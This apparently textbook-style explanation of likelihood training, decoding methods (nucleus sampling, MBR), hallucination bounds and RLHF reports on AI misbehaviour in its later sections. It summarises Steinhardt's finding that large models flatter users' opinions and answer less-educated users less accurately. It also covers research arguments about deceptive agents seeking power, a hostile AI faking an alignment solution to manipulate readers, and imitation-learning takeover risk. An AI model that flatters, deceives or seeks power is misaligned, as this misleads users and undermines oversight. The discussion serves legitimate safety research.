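In open-ended writing, searching for probable text leads to repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row, and measured how predictable each text was to the model.

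| Text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Beam of 16 | 1.5 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% |

Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again, so a search for probable text tends to stay in the loop. People, by contrast, regularly choose words to which the model assigns low probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a basic property of language, since speakers avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way would probably not change it.

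Plain sampling avoids loops but often produces incoherent text. At each position, tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens have tiny probabilities that add up. If they total 1%, a 200-token passage will contain at least one of them 87% of the time.

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy, nucleus sampling, removes this tail. It takes tokens from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a threshold p, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from them. In the earlier example "So long and thanks for", a threshold of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose total is 0.92, and raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.48. An older method, top-k sampling, always keeps the same number of tokens, which may be too few where hundreds of words would fit and too many where only one does.

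Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave a theoretical reason for truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. For example, if the model never overestimates a token's probability by more than 0.001, any token it gives a probability above 0.001 must be possible in real text. However, truncation also discards some rare but good words.

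### People's ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

Loops and empty outputs are extreme cases. To study the whole range, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate GPT-2 continuations with very different probabilities in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. Each continuation was 30 tokens long, so differences in length could not affect the result.

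Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58, an average probability of 0.14 per token, then fell as probability increased further. A continuation of a sports report with a log-probability of −74 made sense, while one at −14 just repeated the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. Texts with probabilities above the peak made up less than 0.5% of the total probability, so sampling rarely produces them, but searching for the most probable text leads directly to them.

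### Is the model at fault, or the rule?

The problem also occurs in larger models. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) reports an exact search on Meta's LLaMA-7B, which is about twenty times larger than the translation and story models in the same study. The model's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The rate was 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further on instructions with complete answers, but some of their non-empty most probable responses were also useless, such as a copied piece of the prompt. These models are old and small by 2026 standards, so the percentages don't show how often the problem occurs in current systems.

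Yoshida and colleagues' explanation, however, applies to models of any size. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, but a small share of training examples contain one of ten equally common bad outputs instead, such as an empty one. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad output has a probability of 10⁻¹³, far higher than that of any good abstract. A perfect model reproduces these probabilities, so its most probable output is bad, although sampling would give a bad output only once in a trillion attempts. For a short sentence with only 20 equally good translations, bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the data before one of them became the most probable. This fits the finding that the problem is worst for open-ended requests and long sentences.

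Sampling has the opposite weakness. If each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, a perfect model's samples contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because at each word the correct spelling is more probable than any particular misspelling.

The blog post *The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models* attributes the loops to training instead. It argues that an ideal model would already reflect how rarely people write in loops, so its most probable text could not be a loop. But in the coin example, a perfect model assigns 100 heads a tiny probability, and that is still the most probable sequence. Holtzman and colleagues' figures suggest that GPT-2 had the frequency of loops about right, since its plain samples contained them no more often than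 human text did. But those samples also had almost twice the perplexity of human text, so the model had errors in the tail of its distribution.

Eikema and Aziz found a similar pattern in translation between English and German, Sinhala and Nepali. Samples from the models largely matched human translations in length and word use, while beam search outputs differed more and were usually shorter. For each held-out sentence, they drew 1,000 samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations among them. On average, these covered between 16% and 58% of the model's total probability, depending on the language pair. When probability is spread this thinly, the single most probable translation is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

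### Choosing by expected utility

Decision theory offers a way to use the whole distribution. The program keeps the learned probabilities and brings in the utility function at the end. Let u(y, y′) be the utility of output y if y′ were the right answer. The program then chooses the output with the highest expected utility:

U(y) = Σ q(y′ | x) × u(y, y′), with the sum running over all possible outputs y′.

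Researchers call this minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR. Vaibhava Goel and Bill Byrne described it for speech recognition in 2000, and Shankar Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation in 2004. Minimum risk training uses the same kind of average to change the model, which MBR leaves unchanged.

Suppose a model translating "Le train est parti" gives a probability of 0.4 to "The train is a party", which is wrong, and 0.3 each to "The train left" and "The train departed". A reader would give either correct translation a score of 0.9 if the other were the reference, but would see nothing in common between them and the wrong one.

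| Output | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The train is a party | 0.4 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 |
| The train left | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57 |
| The train departed | 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57 |

The most probable output is wrong because the correct meaning has split its probability between two wordings. MBR adds those probabilities back together. If the utility were 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else, U(y) would equal q(y | x), and MBR would choose the most probable output. Choosing the most probable output therefore makes sense when only an exact match is useful, as with a password, but not when many wordings are equally good.

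In practice, the program draws samples from the model and uses them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the reference. In the example, ten samples lead to the wrong translation more than a third of the time, and 100 samples do so about 4% of the time. But 100 samples require about 10,000 comparisons, and 1,000 require a million. Researchers have reduced this computation, for example by comparing each candidate with a summary of the samples instead of with every sample.

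MBR also depends on accurate probabilities. If a model gives a total probability of 0.7 to various wordings of the same mistake, MBR will choose the mistake. For utilities between 0 and 1, using the model's distribution q in place of the true distribution p changes the expected utility of any output by at most the total variation distance (TV) between them, so the chosen output is at most 2 × TV worse than the best one. One bad training example in a trillion can change the most probable output completely, but it shifts these expected utilities by no more than a trillionth.

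Eikema and Aziz reported that a simple version of MBR was competitive with beam search in translation and did particularly well where the model was uncertain. This is good evidence that likelihood training had produced usable distributions, although this version of MBR was not a large improvement over beam search.

### When the metric does the choosing

A bilingual reader cannot make 10,000 comparisons per sentence, so u is normally a task metric. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) used neural metrics as u, which are networks that score a translation against a reference. Any flaw in the metric directly affects which output is chosen.

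Suppose the model gives a vague, fluent sentence a probability of only 0.001, but the metric gives that sentence 0.7 whatever the reference is. Its expected utility is about 0.7, higher than the 0.57 of the correct translations. It can be chosen only if it is among the samples, which happens 10% of the time with 100 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. Drawing more samples made the choice more accurate in the previous example, but here it makes the choice worse. BLEURT has a weakness of this kind, so the case is plausible.

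An evaluation with the same metric would count this failure as a success, a problem that *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) calls metric bias. As with training on a metric, a gain needs confirmation from human readers, or at least from a different metric.

### From translation to language models

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) points out that some modern generation techniques are forms of MBR, though people don't usually describe them that way. In majority voting, for example, a model writes many solutions to a maths problem and the program picks the most common final answer. This is MBR with a utility of 1 if two solutions end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. It works even if each individual solution is very improbable.

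Ordinary MBR can only choose among outputs sampled from the model. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this limit by translating the outputs into a simpler structure, where the best answer can be calculated directly. Suppose the answer is a number, the loss is the squared error, and three samples give 10, 20 and 60. The best of the three is 20, but their average, 30, has a lower expected loss. In the paper's experiments, answers calculated this way did better than those chosen by ordinary MBR. The approach needs a task whose answers have such a structure, because there is no practical way to average raw text.

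Researchers have also gone back to older uses of the idea. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) applies it to speech recognition, the task for which Goel and Byrne proposed it. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) combines it with the noisy-channel approach of IBM's early speech recognisers, which multiplied the probabilities from two models.

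### Changing the training instead

Some researchers would rather train a model whose most probable output is the right one. In *Beyond MLE*, Shao, Ma and colleagues define the desired output for tasks such as translation as the most probable one in the true distribution, so the model need not learn the rest of the distribution. If the data contain one output 60% of the time and another 40%, a model trained by maximum likelihood learns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Maximising the average probability instead of the average log-probability means maximising 0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q), where q is the probability the model gives to the more common output. This is highest at q = 1, so the model learns to give that output all the probability.

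A randomly initialized model hardly learns from this objective, because the gradient is proportional to the probability of the whole sentence, which is close to zero at the start. Shao and colleagues therefore use compromises between the two objectives. With these, greedy decoding nearly matched beam search, and BLEU rose by more than 9 points for some models that predict all tokens at once. But their definition of the desired output fails in the example of the three translations, because the ideal model for data with those probabilities would always write "The train is a party".

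Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection to likelihood training in *MIXCE*, which is that it barely penalises nonsense. Moving 5% of a model's probability from real texts to impossible ones raises its loss by only 0.05 nats. The researchers added a term that strengthens predictions in which the model is already confident, and people preferred plain samples from the resulting GPT-2 models. However, ordinary models produced text of similar quality with carefully tuned nucleus sampling, which requires no change to training.

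### A ranking instead of probabilities

Huang and Yuan draw a more radical conclusion. They trained a translation model by maximum likelihood and compared the quality of different outputs with the probabilities the model gave them.

| Output | BLEU | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 10⁻⁴·³ |
| Beam of 1,024 | 8.6 | 10⁻⁴·² |
| Beam of 16 | 27.1 | 10⁻⁵·⁶ |
| Greedy | 25.6 | 10⁻⁶·³ |
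| Human | 42.5 | 10⁻¹⁸·⁴ |
| Sampled | 5.4 | 10⁻⁶²·² |

They argue, against Eikema and Aziz, that the most probable translation would be a good choice if the probabilities were accurate. A sentence has a definite meaning, so every translation that people write should be acceptable, including the most common one. This argument assumes that the data contain no mistakes, and Yoshida and colleagues showed how few mistakes are enough to invalidate it. But Huang and Yuan's training data contained no empty translations, so the probability of 10⁻⁴·³ for an empty translation must be the model's error.

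They propose to read the network as an ordinal utility function, a score in which only the order of the options matters. The softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens' scores, so greedy decoding works without any probabilities. Training can then be seen as raising

score of the recorded token − average score of tokens drawn from the softmax.

The gradient of this quantity differs from that of the log-likelihood by one covariance term. Huang and Yuan multiplied this term by factors from −2 to 2, where 1 gives ordinary likelihood training and 0 gives the new objective. On two translation tasks and one summarisation task, changing the factor made little difference to how well greedy decoding worked. They also proved that, for an unrestricted table of scores, the highest-scoring token at the optimum always occurs in the data. An exact maximum-likelihood solution has the same property, because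 its top token is the most common one in the data, so the proof doesn't favour their reading.

The theory also yields a second set of probabilities. The program multiplies each softmax probability by 1 plus the token's score minus the average score, sets negative results to zero, and rescales. BLEU rose from 5.4 to 20.0 for samples drawn this way, and from 8.6 to 25.9 for a beam of 1,024. Every token whose score is more than 1 below the average drops out, so part of the gain may come from truncation. The new probabilities correctly ruled out the empty translation for 2,736 of 2,737 test sentences, but they also ruled out the human translation for 2,614 of them.

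Treating the model's probabilities only as a ranking suits translation and summarisation, where greedy decoding works well, but it suits open-ended text poorly, where greedy decoding made GPT-2 repeat itself in loops in nearly three quarters of cases. A ranking also contains too little information for minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, because it doesn't show whether two paraphrases have a higher combined probability than a mistake that is more probable than either.

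## Would a perfect predictor of human text do what people want?

If training went perfectly, the loss would fall to the entropy of human text, and the model would continue any text in the same ways as people do, with the same frequencies. Its samples would therefore have the same average utility as human text under any utility function, and that average may be higher or lower than a user wants.

### Copying the bad with the good

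In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern sums up the difference between output that people like and output that is probable as "likeable, not likely". Likelihood training teaches a model to imitate the dull examples in a corpus along with the good ones, as it did in his music experiment. It also does not target weaknesses that the corpus never exposes, because fixing them does not lower the loss.

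Probable text can also be useless. In *Aligning Massive Models*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023) reported that when someone asked the original GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it continued with more questions, such as how to make a bomb, instead of helping or refusing. Apparently such a question is most likely to appear in a list of similar ones. Steinhardt also reported that models with more than about 10 billion parameters tended to agree with opinions the user had revealed, and gave less accurate answers when the conversation suggested that the user had little education. A perfect predictor might do the same, if people in recorded conversations tend to talk to others like themselves.

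Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of the ceiling argument. Suppose k experts produce the data, and each is equally likely to have chosen the output for any given input. A perfect predictor then learns the average of their distributions. Averaging the distributions also averages their expected rewards, so

reward of the model = average reward of the k experts ≤ reward of the best expert.

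If the experts are equally likely everywhere, a model that samples from this distribution provably can never beat the best expert. But if the endgames in a collection of chess games came mostly from endgame specialists, and the openings from opening specialists, a perfect predictor might outplay all of them.

### When an imitator beats its teachers

The theorem applies to sampling at a temperature of 1, and a predictor sampled at a lower temperature can exceed the theorem's limit. Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make a blunder that the other two never make. The perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. If it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time, although each player alone usually blunders. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. But if all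 three players make the same blunder, that blunder has a probability of 0.6, and the predictor picks it every time.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human chess games, drawn from about a billion played on the website Lichess in 2023. Each model learned only from games between players below a certain rating, without seeing the ratings, the board or the rules. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

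| Highest player rating in the data | Model's rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
| 1500 | no higher than its data |

A player rated 1500 scores about 95% against one rated 1000 by the usual rating formula, so the first result is a large improvement. The models surpassed their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions in which lowering the temperature greatly improved the move. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data, which fits the example of the shared blunder.

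The theory assumes that every expert could be asked about every input. Most chess positions after about the fifteenth move have never occurred before, so the models also had to generalise. Chess is also a favourable case because a position often has one best move that many players find. Always picking the most probable token works badly in open-ended writing, as GPT-2's loops showed.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

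The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can require more ability than the people who wrote it had.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The page's author only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to find the factors, which is extremely hard for large numbers. If the primes have 100 digits, there are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ candidates, and a model that can only guess among them loses about 225 nats on the first factor. This loss is avoidable in principle, because the product determines the factors and, if the smaller one always comes first, their order.

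Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though in milder ways. A scientific paper's results section reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day, so the network has to predict those events to predict the text. Authors may spend hours on a paragraph that the network has to predict in one pass per token. Yudkowsky also points out that a mind able to predict someone's mistakes doesn't have to be prone to them itself, just as an actress can play a fool.

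Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Some readers objected that this compares predicting text almost perfectly with being human at an ordinary level. People also have tasks without an upper limit, such as predicting what they will see next, and being human only requires doing them as well as people do. One reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky fell back in the comments on a weaker claim, that human ability is not enough to solve the prediction task. That claim is enough to show that likelihood training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. It doesn't show how far a real network will get, and none is likely to factor 200-digit numbers internally.

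Gwern's and Yudkowsky's arguments are compatible, because Gwern's is about what the model writes and Yudkowsky's is about what it must be able to work out. A perfect predictor could factor the number on the web page, but it would still continue a pupil's half-finished homework with the mistakes such a pupil makes.

### People against models at the training task

People are bad at next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of random web texts on a website. The website revealed the correct token after each guess, as in Shannon's guessing game and in teacher forcing.

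In 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Every player did worse than even the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the odd way the vocabulary divides words, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens.

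Accuracy reflects only a small part of a probability distribution, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so they showed people a passage with two possible next tokens, the true one and one drawn from a small GPT-2 model. People said how likely each was to be correct, and the researchers combined 1,640 answers. People again did worse than fairly small models, though the estimate is rough because it covers only 120 passages and the method assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The researchers also rejected an earlier claim that people have a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, because the human figure came from extending a curve far beyond the data.

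In 2022, models were still worse than people at answering questions and writing code. A small model could therefore beat every person at the training objective while being far less capable overall. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that the models may have predicted text better because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and add that they could still be poor at planning. Most tokens require no planning, so a model can greatly reduce its average loss by learning facts and word frequencies.

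### Why good predictors make false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that a model that fits its training text well may still be unable to avoid producing falsehoods, even if that text contains none.

The proof connects writing with a quiz. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of true ones and a set E of errors. Half the quiz questions are true statements drawn from the training distribution p, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from E. The model q answers "true" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

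share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that q and p give to the statements the model accepts as true.

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Half the questions are true and half are false, so twice the quiz error rate equals the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of true statements that it rejects.
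2. Each accepted error makes up 1/|E| of all errors, and the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. The share of accepted errors is therefore no larger than the probability that the model writes one of them.
3. The share of true statements that the model rejects is p's total probability for all rejected statements, which differs from the model's own by δ.
4. The model's probability for rejected statements falls partly on errors, which it then writes. The rest falls on true statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| altogether. Adding the pieces and rearranging gives the bound.

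For example, suppose the text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the model has learned 800 of them. For the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 errors. The model accepts the 800 birthdays it has learned and rejects everything else. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the true statements and none of the errors, and its quiz error rate is 10%. Here δ is zero, and the bound is 0.2 − 0.0027, or 19.7%. The model writes a false birthday 19.9% of the time.

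*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that, for facts that can't be inferred from other facts, this rate is close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those. The argument gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that the text repeats often.

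The bound applies to good predictors trained on limited data, not to a perfect predictor of true text. A perfect predictor of true text would give every false birthday a probability of zero, which would require information about all 1,000 birthdays, including those missing from its training sample. Real text also contains falsehoods, which even a perfect predictor would repeat, so *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts error rates above the bound.

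The term |V|/|E| also makes the bound useless for yes-or-no questions. With one true answer and one false one, the term equals 1, so the bound is never above zero, even though a model that guesses at random is wrong half the time.

A model can avoid errors by making δ large. In the example, it could write only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned, or say "I don't know" about the rest. Likelihood training discourages both. Steinhardt remarks that people on the internet rarely write "I don't know", so a model that often writes it departs from the data. If the model gave that answer 90% of the time for the other 200 people, its loss on each of their recorded birthdays would rise by 2.3 nats. A small δ does not prove that a model knows the facts, because a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

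### Asking for better text

If a perfect predictor continues bad writing badly, a prompt that looks like the start of good writing should help. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* by prompting GPT-3.5 to write about the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also named a research group, ARC, the model wrote a report presented as a solution. But a report can be presented as a solution without solving the problem, and the text shown was very general. The researchers tried each prompt only once, on a model that had already received further training after maximum-likelihood training.

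Developers can also put labels in the training text. If every tune starts with its rating, a user can ask for a tune that starts with "5 stars". Gwern doubted that this would work, because quality is much subtler than an author's style or a genre. That is a doubt about what a network can learn from limited ratings, whereas a perfect predictor would by definition have learned what the label means. Its output would then follow Bayes' rule:

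q(y | label) = q(y) × q(label | y) / q(label).

Suppose 1% of tunes are excellent, and raters give five stars to 90% of those and to 5% of the others. Then 5.85% of all tunes have five stars, and about 15% of these are excellent. That is a higher share than among all tunes, but most five-star tunes are still not excellent, because the model predicts ratings rather than quality.

Since q(label | y) is at most 1, conditioning on a label can't make any output more than 1/q(label) times as probable. For a label on 5.85% of tunes, the limit is a factor of 17, so a masterpiece that a model writes once in a billion attempts would still have a probability of at most 17 in a billion.

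A perfect predictor trained only on five-star tunes would learn the same distribution. When data is limited, labels help because they let the network also learn melody and notation from the other 94% of the tunes. Labels can also pick out good behaviour that is rare in the data. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict actions in recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with the reward still to come. When prompted with a high reward, it can do better than the random attempts it learned from, because some of them succeed by luck.

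### Asking for more than people could write

A user might want something better than any existing text, such as research that nobody has done yet. To examine what a strong predictor would do with such a request, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that infers from the prompt what kind of world could have produced the text, and then predicts how the text continues. The user can specify that an article claims to contain a proof, but not that the proof is correct, because the user can specify only what would appear in the data.

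They warn that the most likely author of an exceptionally good text may be another AI. In 1990, a record of extremely strong chess would almost certainly have come from human masters, but by 2022 it would have come from a program. Suppose a predictor assigns a one-in-a-million chance that people will publish a full solution to the alignment problem within a year, and a three-in-a-million chance that a hostile AI will publish a fake one to manipulate its readers. A prompt stating that a solution has appeared rules out every other outcome, so only the ratio of these two probabilities matters, and the probability that the AI wrote it is 75%.

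This can be a problem even if the predictor is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare relying on such a predictor to asking a human researcher to do their best impression of a hostile superintelligence and then trusting the advice. They also point out that the method is safe only if hostile AI systems are unlikely to exist anyway, so without further precautions it does not reduce the overall risk.

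Their evidence from real models is thin. An early GPT-3.5 model wrote an article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI writer had written it. When they asked for the author at the start of the article, the model gave a human name. The remark may also have come from later training that taught the model to describe itself as an AI. The argument therefore rests on how an ideal predictor would reason, although its premise that training text includes writing by AI systems is now true.

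They recommend asking the model for the work of people in a world without advanced AI. Marking all training text with its true date and web address would help, because a user could then request an article from a particular source and time. It is less clear whether a model would treat a future date as real. GPT-3.5 often classified news excerpts dated after 2022 as inauthentic, but it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and then accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July, so it did not check dates carefully.

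### A distribution instead of a goal

The pseudonymous writer janus sees an advantage in training on a distribution. A reader commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* quotes janus's term "simulator" for any model that learns to predict data and can then generate new sequences by the same rule. Such a model can continue the words of an honest doctor or a swindler without sharing their goals. Hubinger and colleagues accept the general claim that a predictor can predict agents with any goals, within the limits of its ability.

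According to janus, a data distribution can specify behaviour that no utility function would. For example, a model might be meant to write "left" 60% of the time and "departed" 40% of the time. Expected utility is a weighted average of the two words' utilities, so always writing the better word maximises it. If the two words are equally good, every mixture of them is equally good too. No utility function over single outputs therefore makes the 60/40 split the only best answer, but cross-entropy does. The same holds for other human traits, such as hesitation, inconsistency and stopping when the work is good enough.

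Cross-entropy scores a whole predicted distribution, and developers use that score to adjust the model's parameters. Even if cross-entropy is treated as a utility function with the recorded token as the goal, the trained model need not pursue it. During teacher forcing, the model's output does not change the text that follows, so training does not reward the model for steering a text towards something easier to predict.

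The argument is weaker on whether people want the behaviour that the data specify. A distribution can describe moderate and flexible conduct if somebody has recorded enough of it, but nobody has recorded many ideal assistants at work. On terminology, Zack M. Davis agrees with Yudkowsky that language models are predictors and probably don't run a simulation step by step, but he still thinks janus described one of the most surprising developments of recent years.

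### What a low loss leaves open

The training objective does not determine what kind of process inside the network makes the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues list several that could do so:

- a loose collection of rules of thumb
- a model of the world from which the network derives its predictions
- an agent that tries to minimise its loss
- a deceptive agent that predicts well for now because it wants power later

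Two models have the same loss if they give the same probabilities on the data, but they could still behave differently on prompts that never occur there. They could also differ on very rare prompts, which affect the average loss as little as the wrong dose did in the long leaflet. If an otherwise perfect model wrote something harmful 90% of the time after one prompt in a million, its expected loss would rise by only 0.0000023 nats per prompt.

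Real networks also don't reach the lowest possible loss, and Paul Christiano points out in *Against mimicry* that the outcome then depends on how a system approximates a target it can't match. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes one way this could go wrong. People plan, so a good imitator of human decisions probably has to learn something like planning, but it may learn it slightly wrong. If a person plans only a limited time ahead and the imitator learns to plan without that limit, it could pursue goals in ways no person would. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and said small errors in imitation may be harmless.

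Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such an error would be easy to detect from the data. No human has ever taken control of humanity, and even very thorough human work looks nothing like a plan to guarantee success by doing so. A model clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish thorough work from such a plan, and doing so lowers its loss. Krueger's error could go unnoticed if every recorded action were optimal, but that is not true of any real collection of human behaviour.

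Cohen and Hutter also argue that gradient descent should gradually remove the deceptive agent or put its parameters to better use. During training, the agent's only useful function would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates people, and a constant could do that equally well. They acknowledge that this is not a conclusive proof.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Cohen and Hutter objected that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody was able to, so history is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. Another reader replied that few people want that much power, and that a good imitator would acquire power slowly, as people do. The objection weakens the argument from history, since the data contain no example of a person with such abilities. But a faithful imitator of people with ordinary abilities would still be safe for the reason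 Cohen and Hutter give.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Hubinger and colleagues also consider prediction the easiest objective to train into a network without hidden goals, because it is simple. They worry mainly about an accurate predictor receiving a request that no human author could have fulfilled. Cohen and Hutter assume that people produced all the data, so their argument does not cover a model that predicts the writing of other AI systems.

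## What happens when a likelihood-trained model is optimised for a learned reward?

Developers of chat assistants fine-tune a likelihood-trained model using people's choices between pairs of answers. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices and supplies the reward, as in Gwern's music experiment. The reward model is also a proxy for the utility function and has its own errors.

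### Scores from choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method for goals that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. The reward model gives each clip a score r, and the scores predict the choice:

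P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, 88%. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predictions.

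Training minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the recorded choices. If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 nats when the person chooses A and 1.31 nats when the person chooses B. The reward model therefore also learns by maximum likelihood, but from people's choices instead of their text.

The robot learned its backflip from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. New comparisons arrived throughout training. When the reward model instead learned only from comparisons made at the start, some programs playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the programs' behaviour had changed since those comparisons, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

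### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of posts on the website Reddit. They gave three reasons for calling likelihood misaligned with the goal of a good summary:

- It treats an invented fact no differently from the choice of one synonym over another.
- It rewards the model for giving probability to every human summary, including the bad ones.
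- Exposure bias can make the model's output worse.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" first trained a model by likelihood on human-written summaries. It then fitted a reward model to about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, and used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to train the summarisation model to score higher on that reward. Readers preferred the summaries of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only by likelihood, 43% of the time.

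The tuned models wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over the likelihood-trained models at 6.7 billion parameters. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for likelihood training, so better data may explain some of the gain.

The study also tested whether likelihood predicts which summaries readers prefer. When readers compared two summaries from tuned models, they preferred the one with the higher log-probability under a likelihood-trained model no more than half the time. ROUGE agreed with readers about half the time, and the reward model agreed with them 62% of the time. Likelihood and ROUGE therefore stopped being useful for choosing between summaries once the summaries were good.

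Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to requests of all kinds. They too called the language-modelling objective misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their training had three stages:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained on such answers by likelihood.
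2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers for each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons for the reward model.
3. PPO raised the reward model's score on another 31,000 prompts.

The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Fine-tuning on the written answers and optimising for the reward both contributed. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons against a version that had been fine-tuned on the written answers but not optimised for the reward.

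A model trained on certain people's choices should please those people, so other people's judgements are better evidence of its quality. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues point out that the method captures the stated preferences of a specific group, not human values in general. Even within that group, two people agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

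The first stage also produced direct evidence that a model can become more useful even as its loss gets worse. The loss on unseen answers was lowest after one pass through the data, but further passes improved both the reward model's score and people's ratings. The researchers trained for 16 passes rather than stopping at the lowest loss.

### Does the reward have to cover the whole output?

Many complaints about a text concern a particular token. In the medicine leaflet with the wrong dose, a reader could mark "50" as an error, and training could lower its probability after that prefix. The usual method instead collects only a verdict on the whole leaflet. The reward model then has to infer the reader's objection from that verdict, and reinforcement learning has to identify the token responsible. If readers marked good and bad tokens, developers could raise or lower the likelihood of those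 tokens and avoid much of the computation and instability of reinforcement learning.

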